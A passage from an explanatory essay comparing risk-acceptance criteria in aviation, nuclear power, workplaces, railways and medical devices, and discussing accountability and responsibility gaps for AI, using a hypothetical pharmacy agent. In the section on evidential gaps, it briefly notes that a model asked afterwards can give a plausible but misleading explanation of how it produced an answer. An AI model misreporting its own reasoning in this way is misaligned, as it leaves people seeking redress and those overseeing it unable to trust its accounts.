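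One objection is that added conditions can delay a safer system, and people die during the delay. In the original pharmacy example, where nobody's risk rises, the agent prevents 20 injuries a year, including two deaths. If the chain delayed deployment by a year to meet a condition that cut the agent's injuries from ten a year to eight, it would take ten years to make up for the 20 extra injuries during the delay. The chain would do better to deploy the agent and improve it while it was running.

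This reply is strong against conditions that take long to meet and prevent little harm. It is much weaker when a deployer can meet a condition by narrowing the system's use, as the chain could by keeping kidney patients with the pharmacists. It also depends on the system being safer. Until someone has established that, a delay might be saving lives. Safety was still in doubt when Koopman and Widen wrote, because robotaxi companies were claiming only perhaps one to three million miles each. Waymo's later record has largely removed that doubt for injury crashes in the cities where it already operates.

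The six conditions are also vague in places. "Vanishingly small" negligence sets no numerical limit, and dealing with ethical concerns could mean almost anything. Regulators could use such wording to block a car that would save lives or to approve almost any car, depending on whether they were hostile or friendly to it. The first two conditions are easier to turn into tests, because a regulator can name the groups and the baseline in advance and then count.

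### Which disagreements are about facts

More evidence could settle several of these disputes. With enough driving, Waymo will learn whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers. Researchers can study whether cars need mass deployment to improve, how long each condition delays a launch, and whether a shocking crash slows adoption for months or decades. People who disagree about these questions might all want to save as many lives as possible.

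Two people who agree on every figure could still disagree about what is fair. They might disagree about whether the chain may endanger kidney patients to protect a larger number of other customers, or whether a death caused by running a red light should weigh more than one that no driver could have prevented.

Choosing a baseline involves both facts and value judgments. How much more safely people drive when sober and which drivers the machine will replace are factual questions, though the first is hard to measure. But a passenger might reasonably say that a professional service owes her the standard of a sober driver, whatever the average is. Koopman and Widen therefore treat excluding drunk drivers from the baseline as a policy decision.

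Surveys suggest that the public may expect much more than a positive risk balance, though survey results can't settle how safe is safe enough. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate self-driving cars that were four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe. Waymo's cars are between five and six times as safe as the human benchmark on injury crashes.

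## How aviation, nuclear power and other industries set acceptable risk

Aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, railways and medicine had to decide how much risk to accept long before AI arrived, and their regulators and standards bodies have written down the limits. The limits apply to different things, so anyone who borrows a number from another industry has to check what it measures. Aircraft designers limit the chance that a system fails in an hour of flight, chemical plants limit a neighbour's chance of being killed by the plant in a year, and some rules limit how often an accident may kill 50 people.

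### One in a billion flight hours

Under US rules for airliners, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which in numbers means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A *failure condition* is what one or more failures do to the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, allows higher probabilities for milder effects:

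| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously or fatally injured | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | 1 in a billion |

British regulators derived the last figure in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with their work on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

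$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

All three inputs are round numbers, and accounts of the first differ. The older European guidance, the JAA's *AMJ 25.1309*, also starts from one serious accident per million hours. But the trade magazine Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts the rate in the 1970s at about four per million and describes the target as a deliberate improvement. The overall risk also depends on the number of catastrophic failure conditions, which is assumed to be 100. If an aircraft had 500, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause a catastrophe about once every 2 million hours, five times as often as the regulators intended.

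The FAA does not treat the figure as a target accident rate. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them and the agency's other rules have been acceptably safe in service. That record is a better reason to trust the figure than the original arithmetic.

To show compliance, a manufacturer lists the ways its aircraft could fail, classifies each by severity, and works out which combinations of faults could cause the serious ones. It then estimates how likely those combinations are. Besides meeting the probability limit, the manufacturer must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It must also show that supposedly independent failures don't share a cause, as they could if two cables ran through the same compartment.

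An example in the FAA's guidance shows how a design can meet the one-in-a-billion limit and still break the rules. A main component fails once in 10 million hours, and its backup fails four times in a million hours. Mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours, and between checks nobody would notice that it had failed unless it was needed. The chance of losing both is no more than one in a billion. But the chance that the backup has already failed can reach 4 in 1,000, and the FAA allows only 1 in 1,000 for hidden failures of this kind. Checking the backup every 250 hours would meet that limit.

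Testing can't establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate for software, so regulators look at how the developer specified, wrote and checked the program, and they expect more rigour where an error could do more harm. For the most critical software, the industry standard DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the development process but doesn't assign the software a failure rate.

A manufacturer that can't show compliance doesn't get a certificate for its design. If a danger emerges later, the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

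### Bands for safety functions

Chemical plants, machinery makers and many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The National Academies describe it as a "horizontal" standard, meaning that it applies to a technology across industries. It limits dangerous failures of a *safety function*, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each a band ten times stricter than the one below:

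| Level | Function needed no more than once a year: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
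| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

A SIL 4 emergency valve may fail once in 10,000 uses, but quoting only the right-hand column can make it sound as if it fails once in a billion. The two columns are consistent because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. A function that is needed once a year and fails on 1 demand in 10,000 will fail when needed about once per 88 million hours, close to the upper end of the SIL 4 band in the right-hand column.

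The plant's owner takes the limit on tolerable risk from a regulator or its own policy, not from the standard, and uses it to calculate how reliable the safety function must be. Suppose a tank would overflow dangerously once every 10 years without protection, and the owner tolerates one such overflow in 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail on no more than 1 demand in 500, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

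Engineers can calculate how often valves and sensors wear out, but not how often a programmer will misunderstand a requirement. To claim a safety integrity level (SIL), they must therefore use suitable design methods as well as meet the target failure rate. Someone independent of the project assesses the result, and at SIL 4 that assessor must come from a separate organisation. The standard does not allow anyone to claim a failure rate below the SIL 4 bands for a single safety function.

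Breaking a voluntary standard can have legal consequences, even though it is not in itself illegal. Britain's workplace safety regulator treats such standards as evidence of good practice, which can also raise expectations for old equipment. The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) notes that what is reasonably practicable changes as technology improves, and that modern standards provide a better benchmark than many old plants had when they were built.

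### The US nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, limits the risk to people who live near them. Its 1986 policy statement begins with a goal in words: nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. Two numbers define this more closely, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*:

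- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

At the US death rates of the time, these limits come to about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for death from cancer. The Commission considered 0.1% low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It added that exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily make the extra risk significant.

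Nobody can observe risks this small directly. In 1987 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended supporting the goals with limits on events that engineers can analyse more easily. The reactor core should melt less than once in 10,000 years of operation, a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million, and at least nine out of ten core melts should end without a large release. But a plant that only just met the first and third limits would have a large release once in 100,000 years, ten times more often than the second allows.

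The goals have less legal force than they appear to. The NRC says they do not replace its regulations and cannot be the sole basis for a licensing decision. The advisory committee wanted staff to use them to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not to judge individual plants. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* explains that a plant's operator must comply with its licence, which covers matters such as equipment, procedures and testing. An operator that breaks its licence conditions may have to shut the reactor down, regardless of the reactor's calculated risk.

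### Three regions of risk in Britain

British practice also grew out of nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He argued that the evaluation of risk should rest on public opinion, but that the public didn't have enough information to form an opinion. HSE later extended its guidelines to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which it still publishes as the approach its inspectors use.

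The guidance divides risks into three regions by a person's chance of being killed in a year:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in rare cases |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
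| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk low and take any further reasonable precautions |

Risks in the middle region are tolerable rather than acceptable, meaning that people put up with them because they want the benefits, and expect someone to keep reducing them. The requirement to reduce them is called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under English case law dating from 1949, an organisation may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

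Suppose four people work in a refinery's control room, and the chance of an explosion that kills all four is 1 in 2,000 a year. A blast wall would lower that to 1 in 10,000 and last 25 years. The number of deaths it would be expected to prevent is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2{,}000} - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right) \times 4 \times 25 = 0.04$$

If the refinery values a prevented death at £2 million, the wall is worth £80,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it at any higher price. Under ALARP, the refinery probably has to build it even for £200,000, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. It could refuse to pay £2 million. HSE has never fixed a ratio for every case, but in its evidence to the Sizewell inquiry it suggested factors of up to three for workers and between two and ten for the public, rising with the risk.

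An important advantage of ALARP is that plant operators must keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, so they have to reconsider their precautions whenever a better one becomes available or an existing one gets cheaper. Under a fixed limit, they have no reason to improve once the plant complies. In a British criminal case, the accused organisation has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. HSE can order dangerous work to stop at once, and courts can impose unlimited fines.

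Inspectors seldom need the numerical limits, which HSE says "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry. HSE expects an organisation to start with established good practice, such as a guard on a moving machine, whatever the risk estimate. According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, inspectors look for a specific demonstration of ALARP where good practice doesn't yet exist or where a disaster is possible.

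Regulators may also act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because they were putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

### One accident with 100 deaths

A limit on each person's risk does not restrict how many people can die in one accident. Regulators who want to limit disasters use an *FN curve*, a graph of the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N). A site passes if its curve stays below a limit line.

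HSE draws its line through one point, judging an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived beside large oil and chemical installations. Parliament debated the risk, and after the companies had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

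The slope of the line expresses how a society compares large accidents with small ones. If HSE's point is extended in simple proportion, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The Netherlands long used a steeper guideline for industrial sites, under which it had to be a hundred times as rare:

| Deaths in one accident | HSE's point, extended in proportion | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
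| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in a billion years |

There are good reasons to worry more about one accident that kills 100 people than about 100 accidents that kill one person each. A disaster can destroy a whole community, leaving few people to care for the survivors or rebuild. It may also show that the people in charge have lost control of something they claimed to understand. The NRC also warned that severe core damage could erode public confidence in nuclear power even if it harmed nobody outside the plant.

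Some object to giving large accidents extra weight because every victim's death matters equally. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. Under that formula, an accident with 100 deaths counts as much as 251 accidents with one death each. A regulator who followed it strictly would prevent the single disaster even if the same money could prevent 200 separate deaths. The NRC left this weighting out of its final goals. A modest extra weight is easier to defend if it reflects additional harm, such as the loss of a town, than if it only reflects the attention that disasters get.

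### Railways: the existing system as a baseline

French railway engineers require a new system to be at least as good overall as an equivalent existing one, so they don't have to choose a numerical limit on risk. This rule, known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), resembles a positive risk balance, but it compares a new railway system with an old one instead of a machine with people.

Because the rule applies to overall safety, a new system can be worse in one respect if it is better in another. Suppose an existing metro line has four deaths from platform falls and one from collisions per billion journeys, while a new line with platform doors has 0.5 from falls and three from collisions. The new line passes because its total is 3.5 deaths instead of 5, even though collisions kill three times as many people. The rule also needs a comparable system whose safety record is worth matching,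 which a completely new technology may not have.

German engineers developed *minimum endogenous mortality*, or MEM, which starts from the natural death rate of the people least likely to die, children between 5 and 15. The method puts their yearly risk of death at 2 in 10,000, excluding accidents and birth defects. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, so nobody's yearly risk of death from it may exceed 1 in 100,000. MEM is attractive partly because it doesn't require comparison with an existing railway. But its baseline is out of date, since children's death rates in rich countries have fallen well below 2 in 10,000. Updating it would tighten the limit even if railways hadn't changed.

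European law gives railway companies three ways to show that a significant change is safe. They can follow recognised codes of practice, compare the change with a similar system, or estimate the risk explicitly. For explicit estimates, rules adopted in 2015 include a design target of one in a billion per operating hour for a technical failure that could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths. An independent body assesses the company's work. If the evidence is inadequate, the authorities can refuse permission to put the system into service.

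### Medical devices: weighing benefit against risk

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, an international standard that sets no acceptable failure rate. Each manufacturer has to write its own criteria for acceptable risk, identify what could go wrong, and reduce the risks. It should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training last.

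If a residual risk still exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may assess whether the medical benefit outweighs it. Suppose implanting a heart device kills 2 in 1,000 patients. If it prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 patients with severe heart disease but only 1 per 1,000 with mild disease, the benefit outweighs the risk only for the severe group. The standard allows the manufacturer to narrow the intended use when the benefit doesn't justify the risk, so it could sell the device for severe disease only.

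This approach suits medicine because the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit. It would be much harder to defend for a chemical plant whose owners profit while its neighbours bear the risk. The approach also gives the manufacturer a lot of discretion, so outside review is important. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration reviews higher-risk devices. In Europe, manufacturers pay private bodies, which governments designate and supervise, to assess them. After a sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence and revise its assessment if failures are more common or more harmful than it expected. It may have to recall the device.

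### What the criteria have in common

| Field | What it limits | Limit | Who sets it | If the limit isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Each catastrophic failure condition | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, and no single cause | Aviation regulator | No certificate; repairs or grounding |
| IEC 61508 | Dangerous failure of a safety function | Four bands | Standards body sets the bands; regulator or owner sets tolerable risk | Redesign; possible evidence of poor practice |
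| US nuclear | Risk of death near a plant | 0.1% of the risk from other causes | Nuclear regulator | Review of the rules; the licence binds the operator |
| British workplaces | Yearly risk of death, for anyone exposed | 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public, and ALARP below that | Safety regulator and courts | Orders to stop; prosecution |
| Railways, GAMAB | Overall risk of a new system | No worse than an equivalent system | National rules and standards | No permission to operate |
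| Railways, MEM | Yearly risk of death from one system | 1 in 100,000 | Technical standard | Redesign |
| Medical devices | Residual risk, weighed against benefit | None in the standard | Manufacturer, with outside review | No approval; recall |

The numbers differ widely, but the industries apply them in similar ways. A designer usually knows the criterion before applying for approval and has to produce the evidence, and someone else decides whether it is good enough. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found much the same in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. Government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in those industries and inspect repeatedly, while AI developers mostly govern themselves.

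These industries also name someone who must answer for the risk: the holder of an aircraft's design certificate, the nuclear licensee, the employer or the device manufacturer. That party keeps its duties after approval and can't escape them by blaming a supplier. When an airliner crashes, investigators independent of the airline and manufacturer find out why. In the US they are also independent of the FAA, so they can criticise the regulator that approved the aircraft. Staff can report near misses in confidence, which exposes some problems before anyone is hurt.

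Medical devices are a partial exception because the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must write them down and show an outsider how it applied them.

### False precision

Calculated risks are much less certain than they look. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US group critical of nuclear regulation, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner. Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah according to the original calculations, but twice as likely after recalculation. Real differences between the sites might explain part of the gap, but the change from 13 to 2 shows how much the answer depended on the analysts' assumptions. A threefold difference in calculated risk would therefore be a poor reason to approve one plant and reject another.

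In 1987, the NRC's advisory committee acknowledged a "fundamental inability" to calculate risk precisely, because data vary, physical processes are poorly understood and no analysis is complete. It still thought that goals and calculations would lead to more consistent decisions than judgement alone. That seems right when engineers use the calculations to find a plant's weak points, since an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still show which pump matters most.

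Yearly averages can also hide short periods of much higher risk, such as when operators lower the water level in a shut-down reactor for maintenance (NRC, 1998). If a plant were 50 times as dangerous as usual for one week a year, that week would account for about half of its yearly risk.

Companies can also misapply a sound limit, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain of British practice in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. An easy mistake is to compare each hazard separately with a limit meant for a person's total risk. If a worker faced 20 hazards, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing her in a year, each would be below the 1 in 1,000 limit, but together they would give her a yearly risk of about 1 in 100.

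### When a small rate meets a large fleet

*What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, argues that the usual criteria are too lenient for cars. Its example is a driver-assistance feature that meets a limit of one death per billion hours. If a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars and the feature is used for 1,000 hours in each, that adds up to 100 million hours, and the chance of at least one death is nearly 10%. With a million cars, it is 63%. Fraunhofer says that mature safety-critical car systems are safer in practice than this limit requires, so a new system could meet an established criterion and still be less safe than what manufacturers already achieve.

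Fraunhofer proposes making critical events so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole fleet over the product's lifetime. Instead of waiting for accidents, it would count violations of safety requirements, weighted by how dangerous they are. Experts would usually have to set the weights, and Fraunhofer concedes that the method may not work where they can't set reasonable ones.

The FAA defines an extremely improbable failure as one that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a rate of one in a billion per flight hour gives a 6% chance of a particular catastrophic failure. At the same rate, that chance rises as the fleet grows.

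Fraunhofer's argument is strongest for a feature that adds a new danger, such as braking hard for no reason, to a car that a person still drives, and weaker for a system that replaces the driver. At an average of 40 miles an hour, American drivers are involved in roughly 500 deaths per billion hours. Rejecting a replacement because it might cause one death over the same distance would lead to far more deaths than it prevented. A fleet-wide target also becomes stricter for each car as sales rise, although the risk to any one driver stays the same. That makes sense for a manufacturer trying to avoid recalls, but less sense as a standard for how safe each driver's car should be.

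### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX went through the certification process built around the one-in-a-billion figure. Two of the aircraft then crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS, meant to help the aircraft handle like older 737s, relied on that one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

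Boeing made the critical mistake when it classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, before anyone compared a probability with a limit. The rules allow a major failure to occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single fault. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden a design that depended on one sensor, however reliable the sensor was.

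The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee found in its final report (2020) that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing's tests of the assumption had also left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to work out what was happening while several warnings were going off at once.

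The applicant and the regulator were less separate than they looked, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid them. Delegation gives a regulator expertise it couldn't easily hire, and American manufacturers had used it for decades while flying became much safer. But it works only if those employees can pass on bad news, and the committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the FAA.

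After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and reminded pilots how to respond to the fault. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so, and kept them grounded for 20 months.

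In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Congress changed the certification law in 2020. As Congress instructed, the FAA's current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond, but it still uses the one-in-a-billion threshold.

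## What an accountability gap is

After the 737 MAX crashes, everyone knew to question Boeing, and several public bodies had the power to do so, although people still argue about whether the company's penalties were adequate. After an AI system harms someone, it may be unclear which company to question, and there may be no public body with the power to question it.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, which has to explain itself and may face consequences, and a *forum*, which can question and judge it. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a professional board or a journalist. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition also fits a pharmacy chain that has to explain a wrongly renewed prescription to a licensing board.

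The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they don't have to come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman who can't fine anyone may still get a victim compensated. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency, which helps a forum but can't replace one. By this standard, publishing a system card doesn't make a developer accountable, because the developer decides what goes into the card and readers usually can't demand more or impose a penalty for what they find.

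### Which part is missing

An accountability gap exists when any part of this relationship is missing. The table applies this to the woman with failing kidneys who was hospitalized after the pharmacy agent renewed her full dose.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the agent made a mistake that nobody expected |
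| Evidential | The facts needed for an explanation | No record shows which blood test the agent read |
| Organisational | An actor whose contribution was decisive | The developer, the chain and the supplier of patient records each contributed a little |
| Legal | A forum with the authority to judge | No law gives the woman a claim, and no regulator has power over the agent |
| Financial | Consequences that reach the responsible party | A court orders the developer to pay, but it has no money or insurance |

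Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a patient needs both a record of what happened and a court that will hear the case, and either one is of little use without the other.

Evidential gaps are especially likely when several companies' agents work in sequence. An August 2026 opinion piece in Observer gives a hypothetical example in which one agent helps with a diagnosis, a second writes the prescription and a third dispenses the wrong drug. Each company's log may show that its agent did its job, while no log records what one agent passed to the next. Asking the agents afterwards doesn't solve this, because a model can give a plausible explanation that misrepresents what produced its answer. A shared standard for recording handoffs would help, but the piece points out that companies have a reason to resist one, because the records would also help to assign blame.

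The organisational gap is older than AI. Political scientists call it the *problem of many hands*: so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it. Bovens describes four ways to respond. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, any one member, or each member in proportion to what they did. The last option is the fairest, but someone has to work out what each person did. Holding the organisation to account avoids that work, which is why courts and regulators often do it.

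All four methods assume that the people involved belong to one organisation. With AI, they often belong to several, and each organisation can blame another. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists accountability that is "fragmented across the value chain" among the main obstacles to preventing serious incidents, along with poor documentation of deployed systems.

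Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the subject differently, according to the kind of responsibility that is missing:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. It corresponds to the moral gap in the table.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can't explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system, for example, may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
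- A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. This can happen when an agency replaces caseworkers with software and the real discretion passes to programmers, often at a private contractor.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

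Unlike the other gaps, the active responsibility gap exists before anyone is hurt. A manager who believes that safety is someone else's job creates one when she launches a product. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also show that these gaps have different causes, only some of them technical. Making an algorithm easier to explain may help the doctor, but it won't make a contractor disclose how its software works.

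### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument for a moral gap comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, observed that people usually divide responsibility for a machine according to who controls it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user couldn't have expected that. Matthias thought that machines that learn undermine this arrangement. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

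1. People are responsible only for what they can foresee and control.
2. Nobody can foresee or control the particular actions of a machine that learns.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those actions.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had been adjusting its own program since it went into service. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve, and the mistake is therefore not a defect in the ordinary sense.

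Matthias accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the loss and blames no one. He worried that learning machines would make such cases routine. Society could avoid this by giving up the machines, but he considered that unrealistic.

Many of today's AI systems don't learn while in use. A language model, for example, typically stays the same between updates. The second premise doesn't depend on such learning, though, because even the developer of an unchanging model can't predict its answer to every query.

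### Replies to Matthias

Lawyers can reply that under *strict liability*, a manufacturer or owner owes compensation for certain harms no matter how careful it was. A legislature could therefore close the financial gap even if no one could have predicted the harm. Matthias's conclusion is too broad because he mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. But strict liability doesn't identify anyone who deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough even if the people who build and use AI behave as before.

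Another reply is that people choose to deploy the machine, and they can answer for that choice. In a version of this argument, Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) holds that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can have enough control over whether it inflicts harm to be morally responsible for what it does, even though she doesn't choose its targets. Matthias partly anticipated this. In a footnote he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly disclosing its dangers, but he calls that "a different point". It is separate from the question of who caused the half-hour wait, but it is the relevant point when deciding who should explain the wait and compensate the executive. Matthias later put more weight on power than on prediction. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks that closing the gap means tackling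 companies such as Google and Apple.

Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no such gap, because people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to include new kinds of machine. This argument has some merit, since people can correct a faulty agent, restrict what it does or switch it off, much as they might retrain or dismiss an employee. These steps may prevent another mistake, but they do less for the woman in hospital, because the agent has no money to compensate her and no licence that could be revoked.

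According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's summary, Simpson and Müller accept that some failures may be nobody's fault but deny that this is a moral problem. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same from AI if the risk is as low as technically feasible, both in total and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that nobody yet knows what reasonable precautions are for AI. That objection applies well to an agent that can do almost anything on the internet, but less well to the pharmacy agent, which does one job and whose mistakes pharmacists can count.

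In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some decisions are bad either way, such as which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, and a machine could relieve a doctor of the burden of choosing. But even if nobody deserves blame for the choice, the rejected patient's family can reasonably ask the hospital how the machine made it. Denying or welcoming a gap in blame therefore doesn't remove the other gaps. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, for instance, Khomkhunsorn (2025) rejects the culpability gap but accepts that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

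### Foreseeing failures in the aggregate

A measured failure rate offers a more direct answer to Matthias. The pharmacy chain can't foresee which renewals its agent will get wrong, but it knows the agent will get about 1 in 10,000 wrong. With 10 million renewals a year, and if errors are independent, the number of wrong renewals will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. The chain expects ten injuries a year, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000, so when it switches the agent on, it can be almost certain that someone will be injured.

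Matthias's first premise could mean that people are responsible only for the particular events they could foresee, or only for the kinds of harm they could foresee. On the first reading, a factory owner who poisoned a river could escape responsibility because he didn't know who would drink the water, which nobody accepts. It is more plausible that people are responsible for the kinds of harm they can foresee, and courts often judge negligence in a similar way. But then the second premise has to mean that nobody can foresee the kinds of harm a learning machine will do, which is false for a well-tested machine.

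To be responsible for a system's errors, a deployer needs only enough knowledge to decide whether to accept the risk and enough control to change it. The pharmacy chain has both. It could send kidney patients to a pharmacist, add a check or switch the agent off. Matthias wrote that statistics don't answer the question of responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, that doesn't guarantee that the next journey will be free of errors. He was right about the guarantee, but a deployer can be responsible without one.

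A company can also foresee a kind of harm that has never happened before. Koopman and Widen recount how a robotaxi company tried to present the dragging of a pedestrian as unforeseeable. Another car had thrown her into the robotaxi's path, which was unusual, but the robotaxi then stopped and moved off again without determining where she was. A designer could have anticipated the danger of that without imagining how she came to be there.

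A company can foresee harm without deserving blame for it. If the agent injures ten people a year where pharmacists would have injured thirty, and no better option is available, the pharmacy chain may have done nothing wrong by using it. The chain still owes those ten people an explanation and a remedy, because it chose and profits from a policy that it knew would hurt someone. The moral gap therefore stays partly open even when the aggregate rate is known, but the chain can fairly be asked to answer for the injuries.

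This reply has three limits. First, it covers only failures that somebody has measured or could reasonably have anticipated. A rate based on ordinary renewals is little help in predicting failures from a corrupt update or a new form of attack. A deployer also shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by not measuring, so it has to answer for ignorance it could have avoided.

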